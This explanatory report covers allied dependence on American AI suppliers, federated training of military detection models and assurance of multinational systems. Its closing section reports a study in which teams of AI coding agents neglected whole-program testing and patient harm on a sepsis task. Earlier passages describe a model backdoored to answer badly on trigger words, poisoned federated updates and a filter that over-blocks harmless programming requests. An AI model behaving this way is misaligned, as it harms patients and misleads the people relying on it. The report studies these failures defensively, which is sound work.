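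The episode shows that the United States can cut off close allies without warning, and that a supplier may have to cut off more people than the government intended. It concerned commercial use and cyber defence, and does not show that any allied command system failed. There is no public sign that it affected NATO's Maven, which works with models from Mistral and Meta on NATO's own servers.

### The Pentagon's own change of supplier

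The United States had already created a problem for itself by rejecting Anthropic. After the company refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, formally declared on 3 March 2026 that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a supply chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon exclude a product that somebody might interfere with. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had never applied it to an American company before. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days.

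Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one version of the designation. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the government's evidence "slim", and she found unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. That decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from Pentagon work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

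On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government. The request was still pending in November, so the designation remained in force.

Anthropic told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI that never changes. The majority did not think Anthropic meant any harm, but the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A European ministry could make much the same argument about any American supplier whose updates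 it needs. The dissenting judge thought the law covered only deception and sabotage, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the US government's demands or risk the same label.

The designation does not bind allied governments, so an ally may still use Claude in its own systems. Problems arise when those systems share a supplier or a connection with the Pentagon. If a Norwegian company sells one planning tool, built on Claude, to both Norway and the Pentagon, it has to remove Claude from the American version. It can then either maintain two versions, which may give different answers about the same plan, or make the same change to Norway's version. An ally working as a guest on the American Maven gets whatever model the Pentagon has chosen. There is no public case of the United States refusing a connection because an ally's system contained Claude, but a careful ally would ask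 before building such a system.

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Anthropic's model. The 180-day period ended on 2 September, but on 11 September the Pentagon still expected to need until October to move its classified work, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS that the change had not hampered operations, according to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026). Palantir supplies the platform, so his statement is not independent evidence.

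Even so, the Pentagon had favourable conditions for the change. It could keep using Claude in the meantime, it had several other suppliers under contract, and Maven itself stayed in place. An ally that lost its model overnight would have none of those advantages unless it had arranged them in advance. The June restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so an ally that began looking for a replacement on 12 June would probably have regained access to Fable long before the replacement was ready.

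### American systems, European systems or both

American officials want allies to buy American systems now. A State Department spokesperson said that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, and General Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, has praised Maven's flexibility. The best argument for this position is that Russia may test the alliance before European companies have an equal product, and soldiers would then fight with weaker tools for the sake of independence. Allies that share one platform can also train together on it and exchange data with the American forces that would reinforce them. Supporters can add that the June order lasted less than three weeks and that an ally is even safer running the software on its own servers.

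In November 2026 ICDS called for national and joint efforts to build "an entire European AI ecosystem", so that European allies can use advanced military AI without the United States. The reason is that Washington might stay out of a European war or use access as leverage. *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott 2026), a paper from the American Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the United States suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine in October 2026, including early warning of ballistic missiles. If American forces leave Europe, compatibility with them also becomes a weaker reason to buy American. European companies are also unlikely to catch up if their own governments keep buying from their competitors.

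A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments are reaching a third position, which is to work with American suppliers where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it benefits if governments think this way. The position is still reasonable, because a force can use the best tool every day and keep a weaker one ready. The Pentagon has also tried to avoid depending on one model since its dispute with Anthropic.

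Some invented figures show what the choice depends on. Suppose the American system is worth 100 points a day to a headquarters, the European system is worth 70, and the American system is cut off for one 19-day period in a year. In a war, each of those days would matter a hundred times as much.

| Choice | Points lost if the cut-off comes in peacetime | Points lost if it comes in a war |
|---|---|---|
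| American system only | 1,900 | 190,000 |
| European system only | 10,950 | 67,380 |
| American system with a practised substitute | 570 | 57,000 |

A force that expects cut-offs only in peacetime should prefer the American system to the European one, because it would otherwise give up 30 points every day to avoid a short interruption. If there is a serious chance of a cut-off during a war, it should prefer the European one. The substitute does best in both columns, but its scores leave out the cost of maintaining it and hold only if staff can use it well from the first hour. They also depend on somebody making a European system worth 70 points. A company that earns money only from keeping a reserve product ready will struggle to maintain that quality, so at least some governments have to use European systems every day, which means the third position depends on part of the second.

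### Replacing Palantir

Among the countries seeking European alternatives to Palantir, Germany has made the clearest decision, with its cyber command rejecting Maven. But the German forces did not have Maven, so they did not need to replace it. The Netherlands has a harder job because it must replace Palantir software it already uses.

France's experience suggests that replacing American software takes years. The armed forces ministry began developing a data platform, Artemis.IA, in 2017 and in 2022 awarded the contract to roll it out. France's domestic intelligence agency bought Palantir's software in 2016 as a temporary solution, but in December 2025 Palantir announced that the agency had renewed the contract for another three years. Software bought as a temporary solution can easily become permanent when analysts have built their work around it.

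Helsing, a German defence AI company, has also formed an alliance with Mistral to develop military AI. But in October ICDS, which supports European systems, warned in *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026) that Europe "risks trailing" in this field. Europe has little of the compute needed to train frontier models. It would also need American chips, as France did for Asgard. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to some countries. An entirely European system would therefore be a much larger and slower project than a European model or platform.

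The models may be easier to replace than the platform. French forces and NATO's Maven already use Mistral's models. In Anthropic's tests after the June order, Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable and wrote the same exploit code. This is limited evidence of how well weaker models can do, because the tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report and Anthropic had an interest in showing that other models could find them. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 outperforms every other model on harder cyber work. There seems to be no public comparison of Mistral's models and the best American ones on military staff work. Governments could run one at modest cost using old exercises.

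A Chinese model on an isolated server could not send secrets to Beijing, but its developer could have trained it to give bad answers when a prompt contains certain words, and testers might not find those words. Few defence ministries would accept that risk for targeting, so the practical substitutes are European models and open-weight American ones. An ally that has already stored an open-weight American model can keep running it even if it cannot get later versions.

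Many separate replacements could also make the alliance worse at fighting together, a danger GLOBSEC calls unmanaged decoupling. If France, Germany and the Netherlands each choose a different platform and NATO keeps Maven, engineers will have to translate between four data models. NATO's labelling standards would show who may see a report, but not whether "damaged vehicle" has the same meaning on two platforms. The three governments could prevent most of this without buying the same product, by agreeing on a common data model first and requiring every supplier to pass the same tests at the CWIX exercise.

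NATO has said little in public about preparing for such a loss. Before its summit in Ankara in July 2026, an official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who formerly led NATO's cyber policy, explained that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they have no consensus. For now, most of the preparation falls to national governments.

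### A continuity plan for one ally

Birch, the ally with one national server in the earlier examples, relies on Alder for its planning tool. Suppose 10,000 of Birch's staff also use a hosted model from an Alder company. Birch wants to keep working if it loses access to either the tool or the model.

Birch officials start by listing, for every important task, the model, platform, cloud, chips, data and engineers it needs, and which company or government could withdraw each one. They also have to ask contractors what their products rely on, because a translation tool bought from a Birch company may send text to an Alder model. The list should separate different kinds of loss, since a substitute for one may be useless against another.

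| What Birch loses | What would keep it working | What would not help |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier, after a dispute over contract terms | A second model from any country | A backup contract that resells the same model |
| All new models from Alder, after an export order | A model already on Birch's own server | A second hosted model from Alder |
| Updates and repairs for the platform | The source code, and engineers who know it | A copy of the data alone |
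| Alder's intelligence | Birch's own sensors, or another ally's reports | Any AI model |

Ukraine's loss of missile warnings belongs in the last row because American sensors produced the warnings. A European language model could have helped Ukrainian officers read them faster, but it could not have replaced the sensors.

Birch then installs an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on its server. By the earlier estimate, the server's eight chips can handle ordinary demand but only about a quarter of requests at the peak. Birch therefore decides in advance which sections come first, perhaps intelligence and air defence, and which can wait or write their own briefs. The people responsible for each task test the model on that task every few months, because instructions written for the hosted model may work badly with a different one.

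Birch has to copy the data out of the supplier's system before the cut-off. Copying 100 terabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second link takes more than nine days, while copying one new terabyte each night takes just over two hours. Birch should also export the definitions, source records, security labels and links between objects. A list of 40,000 vehicle sightings is of little use without the links that show which sightings were of the same vehicle. The only convincing test of the copy is to load it into a different system and use it to answer real questions.

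Birch can ask for a contract that gives it six months' notice of any withdrawal, the right to keep running the last version, and a copy of the source code held by a third party for release if the supplier stops maintaining it. It can also require the supplier to name every model inside the product and report changes. These terms are useful in a commercial dispute but offer much less protection against an export order, because a supplier threatened with criminal penalties will obey its own government first. Birch has to negotiate that protection with Alder's government, which could, for example, grant a standing licence covering Birch's forces and agree to give notice before any change. Lutnick can alter the June list at any time, which shows how weak an informal exemption would be.

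Birch's officials should also ask who would lose access under an order based on nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from another American law firm, advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. In a joint headquarters, such a check would let Alder's officers keep their tool while Birch's officers lost it. That is better than a shutdown for everyone, but the headquarters would need a procedure for Alder's officers to use the tool on behalf of Birch's officers, if the order allowed it.

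Finally, Birch rehearses losing access. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 11:21 on a Friday night, Brussels time, so the first exercise should start without warning at a similarly inconvenient hour. Organisers switch off the hosted model and the planning tool, then measure how long each section takes to produce its first usable report and how many errors it makes. A later exercise should last about three weeks, because staff can work around a missing tool for a day but not for a month as unsorted reports pile up.

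The exercise should include the return to normal. Engineers have to merge the records made during the cut-off with the old ones, check for duplicates, and retest the restored model in case it has changed. Fable came back in July with a stricter filter that blocked harmless programming requests more often and passed them to an older model. A headquarters that had used Fable to repair its own software would have got different answers to some familiar requests.

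## Training a model together without pooling secret data

An ally that helped train a model and keeps a full copy on its own server worries less about losing access to it. But a good detection model needs many pictures, and most of the useful ones may belong to allies that will not share them. Federated learning lets these allies train one model on all their data by exchanging changes to the model instead of the pictures themselves.

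Coalition partners have good reasons to train a model together without pooling their data. Barclay and colleagues point out that allies often operate in neighbouring areas, so each collects pictures that the others lack. Those pictures may be too large to send over a slow satellite link, and they can reveal where a camera is and how good it is.

### One round of federated learning

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three allies from the earlier examples, want a model that finds missile launchers in drone pictures. They agree on a server to coordinate the work, then repeat these steps:

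1. The server sends the current model to all three allies.
2. Each ally trains its copy on its own pictures, using its own computers.
3. Each ally returns an update, which lists how much training changed each parameter.
4. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model.

*Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes the same procedure for companies that want to check hardware without revealing their designs. The server begins each round by choosing who takes part. In an alliance, governments would have to agree on who makes that choice and which country hosts the server.

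The usual averaging rule gives each member a weight equal to its share of the examples:

combined update = (n₁ ÷ N) × u₁ + (n₂ ÷ N) × u₂ + (n₃ ÷ N) × u₃

Here n is the number of pictures an ally holds, u is its update and N is the total number of pictures. For one parameter, a round might look like this:

| Ally | Pictures | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80,000 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
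| Birch | 15,000 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Cedar | 5,000 | 0.05 | +0.60 | +0.03 |
| Combined | 100,000 | 1.00 | | +0.08 |

With equal weights, the combined update would be about +0.17, roughly twice as large.

Cedar's update might be so large because Cedar alone has photographed a new type of launcher. In this round its contribution only cancels Birch's, so the parameter changes only by Alder's contribution. Cedar can push the parameter in the same direction again in later rounds. But the rule is designed to minimize the average error over all 100,000 pictures, and if only 500 of them show the new launcher, a model can miss every one and still do well on the other 99.5 percent.

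Weighting the allies equally would make each of Cedar's pictures count 16 times as much as one of Alder's. This would help the model learn to recognize the launcher, but it would also magnify the effect of any mistakes in Cedar's labels. The allies could instead give extra weight to pictures of rare vehicles, whoever took them. Cedar could also train its own copy further at the end, though only Cedar's drones would benefit. Whatever they choose, the allies should test the model on each type of vehicle separately.

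Weighting members by their number of examples also relies on each member to report that number honestly. A member can gain influence over the model by claiming more pictures than it has. Reporting the true number reveals to the others how much that member has collected.

### How close it comes to pooling the pictures

Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Object Detection*, measured how much accuracy federated learning loses. They work for Sherpa.ai and used its federated learning platform. They took a public set of drone pictures showing seven military classes, such as tanks and artillery, and divided it unevenly among four cloud computers that stood in for drones. In each of ten rounds, every computer went through its own pictures ten times, and then the server averaged the results. For comparison, they also trained one model on all the pictures and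 a separate model on each drone's pictures.

The table gives the results for their best model. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| Class | One drone alone | Federated | Pooled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven classes | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Soldier | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Multiple rocket launcher | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Radar | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

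On average, federated training recovered most of the benefit of pooling data. But it fell further short of pooling on radars and rocket launchers, which commanders would badly want to find.

The researchers also limited each link to 600 kilobits a second, which raised the training time from 2 hours to 3 hours 20 minutes. At that speed, 16 megabytes of parameters take about three and a half minutes in each direction, or about 70 minutes over ten rounds, so the slow link accounts for most of the delay. Cedar's 1-megabit radio could easily handle a model of this size, but it would need about 13 days to send a language model with 70 billion parameters once, at two bytes per parameter.

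Real allies would probably get worse results than these four computers did, because allies use different cameras and may have different names for the same vehicle. The pictures in this test all came from one collection with one set of labels.

### When one ally needs 30 hours

Suppose one round of local training takes Alder 1 hour, Birch 6 hours and Cedar, on its laptops, 30 hours. In synchronous training, the server waits for all three to finish, so each round takes 30 hours and ten rounds take twelve and a half days. Alder's computers are idle for 29 of every 30 hours.

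Many operators do not wait that long. According to *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (2026), they often average the updates once a fixed share of members, such as 80 percent, has replied. Because Cedar, the poorest ally, is always last, this rule would exclude it from every round. Each round would then take only 6 hours, but the model would be trained without Cedar's 5,000 pictures, which include every picture of the new launcher.

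In asynchronous training, the server applies updates as they arrive. Over 30 hours, Alder would send thirty updates, Birch five and Cedar one, and Cedar's update would be based on a model that was by then 30 hours old. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a compromise in which the server collects a fixed number of updates before it changes the model. This reduces the server's work, but fast members still contribute more often.

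Tests of asynchronous training have had mixed results. *Scalable Asynchronous Federated Modeling for Spatial Data* (2025) tested machines with unequal numbers of processor cores on a supercomputer in Saudi Arabia, and the asynchronous method's advantage grew as the machines became more unequal. *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* ran simulations in which half of 16 members were four times slower than the rest. Limiting the size of each update made training 1.2 times faster than ordinary asynchronous training.

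However, waiting for every site worked better in a test closer to an alliance's situation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*, used four unequal supercomputers belonging to the US Department of Energy to adapt a language model with 7 billion parameters to chemistry. Each site had a different kind of problem. They ran four methods for 17,000 seconds each. Waiting for every site produced a better model than either asynchronous method, probably because the asynchronous methods favoured the sites that reported most often.

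The best method in this test matched each site's amount of training to its speed. It beat waiting by 4.5 percent, batched updates by 12.9 percent and immediate updates by 19.3 percent. The 4.5 percent margin is small and comes from a single short comparison, but the method would suit Cedar, which could train on about 170 pictures a round, finish in an hour and get through all 5,000 every 30 rounds.

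Li and colleagues also found that access to a computer can matter as much as its speed. Large jobs on one of the four machines typically waited more than 100 hours to start. A national server could be just as busy in a crisis.

A short grace period is enough when members have similar speeds. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), groups of older and newer chips trained a model together, with the slowest 18 percent behind the fastest. Some groups were idle when the server waited for every update, but when it waited only for a short grace period and then went ahead with the updates it had, at least one group was always working. Cedar is thirty times slower than Alder, so a short grace period would not help it.

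Cedar could also send unfinished work. Training calculates changes from a model's last layer back to its first, so a slow member has the changes for the last layers ready when time runs out. *Adaptive Deadline and Batch Layered Synchronized Federated Learning* (2025) describes a way to use these partial results. Alternatively, the alliance could give Cedar a smaller model containing only some of the shared parameters. In both cases, parts of the full model would learn little from Cedar's pictures.

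Distillation trains one model to imitate another's answers, so the models don't have to be the same size. Each ally trains whatever model its computers can run and applies it to a common set of harmless pictures. The server then trains the shared model on the combined answers. For 10,000 pictures and seven classes, at four bytes per probability, an ally's answers take up 280 kilobytes. But if none of the common pictures looks like the new launcher, the answers will contain little of what Cedar has learned about it. *Stragglers Can Contribute More* (2025) applies distillation to asynchronous training. There seem to be no public results for distillation or partial models among real allied forces.

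Better hardware may be the simplest remedy. Alder processes 80,000 pictures in an hour, so a computer with one-sixteenth of Alder's capacity could process Cedar's 5,000 in the same time. Alder might find it cheaper to lend Cedar such a computer than to redesign the training. Cedar would have to trust the computer with its pictures, but could keep it on its own territory.

### How updates leak data, and two protections

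An update can reveal the data behind it because training calculates the update from that data. In the simplest case, a model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds a constant. After training on a single picture, the change in each weight is proportional to the pixel's brightness times the model's error, and the change in the constant is proportional to the error alone. If a weight changed by 0.40 and the constant by 0.50, the pixel's brightness was 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.8. Repeating this for every pixel recovers the whole picture.

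Updates based on thousands of pictures are much harder to reverse, but an attacker may still be able to tell whether a particular picture was among them. *United We Defend* (2026) tested seven such attacks on federated training with ordinary public photographs and no defences. The attacks scored 0.77 on average and the best scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ally with a picture of a certain submarine could use such an attack to find out whether another ally had the same picture. The tests show that the risk is real, but not how large it would be for military pictures.

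Secure aggregation hides each member's update from the server. Every pair of allies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. Suppose Alder and Birch choose 5, Alder and Cedar choose 2, and Birch and Cedar choose 7:

- Alder sends 0.08 + 5 + 2 = 7.08
- Birch sends −0.03 − 5 + 7 = 1.97
- Cedar sends 0.03 − 2 − 7 = −8.97

The server can't compute any ally's contribution from these numbers, but their sum is the correct +0.08. Real systems use far larger random numbers and a separate set for every parameter.

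The extra work is mostly coordination. Three allies need three shared secrets, while all 32 NATO members would need 496. If Cedar's link fails halfway through a round, the random numbers no longer cancel, and the others need extra messages to remove them. The method is also awkward for asynchronous training, because the members have to contribute to the same total. It offers little protection in a small group. If Alder and Birch share their contributions with each other, they can subtract both from the total and find Cedar's.

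Adding noise can protect Cedar even then. Each ally first limits the size of its update, then adds random numbers that obscure traces of individual pictures. The formal version of this method, differential privacy, mathematically limits how much anyone can learn from the result.

Noise reduces accuracy, especially when there are few members. Suppose each member adds noise with a typical size of 0.3 and the server weights everyone equally. With 1,000 members, the noise mostly cancels and leaves an error of about 0.01. With three, the typical error is 0.17, as large as the equally weighted update in the example. Allies could use less noise if they wanted to hide only single pictures rather than a country's whole contribution. But the limit on the size of each update also reduces the influence of rare knowledge. If the limit were 0.20, Cedar's +0.60 would shrink to +0.20 while Alder's and Birch's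 updates stayed the same.

Neither protection determines who may use the finished model, so each ally must still agree to its release. Each country must also approve the model before running it on its own networks.

### Catching a corrupted update

An enemy who gets into one member's computers can damage the model for everyone. The intruder might change the labels on that member's pictures or alter the update itself. Cedar's small weight offers little protection, because the averaging rule does not limit the size of an update. If an intruder changed Cedar's +0.60 to +60, the combined update would rise from +0.08 to +3.05.

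The allies would probably notice such a crude attack because the model would soon stop working, but they might miss one that taught the model to overlook a single type of vehicle without harming its general performance.

Limiting the size of updates helps, and so does replacing the average with the median, the middle value. The median of +0.10, −0.20 and +60 is +0.10, so the intruder gains almost nothing. But the median is also +0.10 when Cedar honestly reports +0.60. A defence that ignores unusual updates will tend to ignore those from the only ally that has seen the new launcher, because no one can tell from the numbers alone whether Cedar has made a discovery or has an intruder.

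Someone therefore has to inspect suspicious updates, but secure aggregation is designed to stop anyone from seeing a single member's update. The allies could test the shared model after every round and return to the previous version if it got worse. Testing would reveal some kinds of damage but not which member had caused it. Testers also can't check for a hidden weakness unless they happen to have pictures that expose it.

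A better compromise may be to average the updates inside an enclave, the protected memory that NATO wants for its commercial cloud. Software approved by all three allies could check each update there and release only the average. The allies would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software, but no ally would see another's update. For a small group of governments, this is probably safer than secure aggregation alone, which would give them little privacy and make a corrupted member harder to find. Researchers are also working on defences for particular kinds of military data, such as the one for radar images in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026).

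### From the 2019 coalition research to drone trials

American and British researchers recognised many of these problems in a joint programme funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) described how the United States, the United Kingdom and an invented country called Kish could train a model together. They could either send their data to a partner with enough computing power or each train a model and have a server combine the results. In both examples, the central computers were American.

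Verma and colleagues also worked out when another country's data is worth having. A partner gains when the data increases its number of good examples, Q × (1 − ν), where Q is the total number of examples and ν is the share with errors. The rule assumes that errors are fairly rare. Suppose Birch has 15,000 pictures, 2 percent of them with wrong labels, and Cedar offers 5,000 with 10 percent wrong. Birch's supply of good pictures would grow from 14,700 to 19,200. But if all of Cedar's good pictures duplicated Birch's, Birch would gain no new good pictures and would add 500 mislabeled ones.

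One proposal for allies with very different data is to exchange a small number of examples. Cedar could release a few pictures of the new launcher that reveal little about its cameras, and Alder and Birch could add them to their own training data. If the allies can't exchange any pictures, software can record the conditions that each country's model has learned about and choose a suitable model or combination for each new case. The evidence for both methods was a toy problem in which three sites measured the same electronic component under different conditions. Simple averaging missed the true relationship, while both methods came fairly close to it. This work was a useful early account of the problem, but it did not include a field trial.

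The best-known later defence project is FEDAIR, which the Swedish company Scaleout ran as part of NATO's DIANA programme. Drones and ground units trained models on their own data, and portable servers at local command posts combined the updates. Oracle, which supplied the servers, reports that the local posts could keep combining updates when cut off from central command. This design would suit an army whose communications are being jammed. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026) says that the company has also tested federated training in live exercises with real drone video.

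Neither company gives the number of drones, the accuracy before and after training, or how long each training round took. Both sell the equipment, so their accounts are weak evidence of how well it works. In June 2026 Scaleout began a partnership with AI Verse, a French company that makes artificial training pictures. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* explains that these pictures could be used to produce a first model before troops have collected enough real ones, and that federated training would then improve the model. The article gives no performance figures either.

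The measured results for military drone pictures come from a simulation, and the figures for leaks and for limiting the size of updates come from experiments on ordinary public data. Li and colleagues used four real supercomputers in different places, but all of them belonged to one government department, and the data was not secret. There are also small civilian deployments, such as the one described in *Private Computation Space*, which applied federated learning to a single greenhouse plant over a 14-day cycle. That is a much easier setting than a battlefield where an enemy may jam the network.

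There appears to be no public trial in which several allies trained one model on classified data that stayed in its home country. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that finds targets in radar images, still treats federated learning as a future step. Products are also hard to compare because, as *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments* (2026) points out, researchers have no standard tests for federated learning on small field computers.

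### Sharing the data, or access to it

Close allies sometimes find it easier to share the training pictures themselves. At a British Army experiment in 2026, British, American and Australian troops shared training data for drone swarms, going beyond the earlier AUKUS exchanges of finished models. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the three countries spent two weeks preparing and one week taking turns to fly missions. A drone pilot called adding the pictures "a mammoth task". The army did not publish accuracy figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the extra data helped.

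Ukraine instead lets partners train models on its own platform. In September 2026 it gave Britain access to this platform, Avengers AI Labs, which holds more than 5 million labelled battlefield pictures. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that British companies can train models inside the platform's secure perimeter but can't download the pictures. Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays the release of data to protect its troops.

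This is simpler than federated learning when one country has most of the data. No ally has to wait for another's laptops, and the host can watch what each visitor does. But visitors have to trust the host with their software, and the finished models may reveal something about the pictures. The arrangement also doesn't help three allies that each have secrets they won't put on another's computers. When Britain announced the agreement, it was still inviting up to a dozen companies to apply, so their models will be the first test of how well the arrangement works for a foreign partner.

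## Testing and approving a system built from several nations' parts

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar finish training their detection model and each government approves it. They then connect it to Cedar's drones, to the server where Birch combines detections with intercepts, and to Alder's planning tool. Engineers have tested each part in its own country, but nobody has tested the whole chain, from a picture of a forest in Cedar to a plan on an officer's screen.

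*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk, provided it stays within a defined scope. Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom worked in the Pentagon's AI office, want developers to write an assurance case, which ties each claim about the system to evidence. The accreditation that NATO's Maven received mainly concerns security, and a secure system can still mistake lorries for missile launchers.

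Separate approvals can miss faults even within one country. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot that passes two reviews. Security testers look for familiar software flaws, and a safety board confirms that the machinery is reliable. Neither group checks whether an altered picture could make the robot move dangerously.

### How approved parts fail together

A change in the input can be enough. Suppose the allies' detector catches 95 percent of military vehicles and raises a false alarm for 2 percent of other objects. On Alder's test range, one object in ten was a military vehicle. Among 10,000 objects there, the detector would find 950 of the 1,000 vehicles and wrongly flag 180 of the other 9,000, so 84 percent of its alerts would be correct.

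Cedar's border has much more civilian traffic, and only one object in a hundred is a military vehicle. Out of 10,000 objects there, the same detector finds 95 of the 100 military vehicles and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 other objects. About 32 percent of its alerts are correct, although nobody has changed the software. If Cedar's cheaper cameras doubled the false-alarm rate to 4 percent, only about 19 percent of alerts would be correct.

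Information can also be lost between systems. Suppose the detector gives a high confidence score to 100 of those 293 border alerts. Of these, 85 are right, compared with only 10 of the other 193. If Birch's message format has no field for the score, the server receives all 293 reports without it, and Birch's officers cannot tell the alerts that are right 85 percent of the time from those that are right about 5 percent of the time.

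Different model versions cause similar trouble. A new version of the detector might divide launchers into two types, and Birch's older software might discard both labels because it recognises neither. One system's output can also affect what another system reports. If Alder's planning tool marks a barn as suspicious after one alert, and Cedar's drones then need less evidence to raise an alert near that barn, the next alert will seem to confirm the first.

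When such a system fails, each country can blame another. Cedar can blame the model, Alder can blame Cedar's cameras, and Birch can blame a message format that all three accepted. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for British defence projects, requires teams to consider failures that spread from one system to the next, but it cannot require another government's engineers to do so.

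### When a second detector agrees

The allies can reduce false alarms by acting only when two detectors agree. If the second detector is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct alerts (95 × 0.95) and only about 4 of the 198 false ones (198 × 0.02). About 96 percent of the alerts from both detectors would then be correct, but the allies would miss about 10 in every hundred vehicles instead of 5.

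If the two detectors make all the same errors, the second flags the same 95 vehicles and the same 198 other objects as the first. Their agreement adds no information, and an alert is still right only 32 percent of the time. Allies that use the same supplier's model may be close to this situation.

Partial overlap also makes agreed alerts much less reliable. If the second detector repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms, an agreed alert is right about 82 percent of the time. If it repeats a quarter, an agreed alert is right about 65 percent of the time. Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee independence, because both may have trained on the same public pictures or started from the same open-weight model.

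Allies can measure how much two detectors' errors overlap without looking inside either model. They run both on 10,000 pictures that contain no military vehicles and count the pictures in which both report one. If each detector is wrong on about 200 pictures, independent detectors would share about 4 errors, and identical ones would share all of them.

The measurement matters because software that combines reports can hide the problem. Each alert from an independent detector multiplies the odds that a vehicle is present by 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5. If Birch's server counts three copies of one alert as three independent alerts, it calculates a probability of 99.9 percent when the correct probability is 32 percent.

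A shared model may also lead allies to make the same choice when they should divide the work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents with identical instructions, each choosing between two services without seeing the others' choices. They could complete eight jobs only if they split up between the services. When every agent chose the service that had just worked, the group completed fewer jobs than it would have averaged by choosing at random in the best proportions. Three allies using the same planning tool might each send their only spare drone to the same river crossing.

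### Two studies of AI agents in teams

If AI agents do more of the staff work, the lack of a clear owner can become a problem inside the software. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. The team had a project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of a program. One task was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records and two goals they could not both meet: catching at least 95 percent of cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and tested the finished programs on 100 other patients.

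With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. The second task was a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A single-agent test therefore did not show how a team would behave, and a small gap on one task did not mean a small gap on the other.

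To find out why, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to attempt a repair when they did notice. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. On the sepsis task, these behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the difference between single agents and teams. The link was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

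Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to alter any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Across the five models, teams with both changes caught about 32 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams did. All five models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently.

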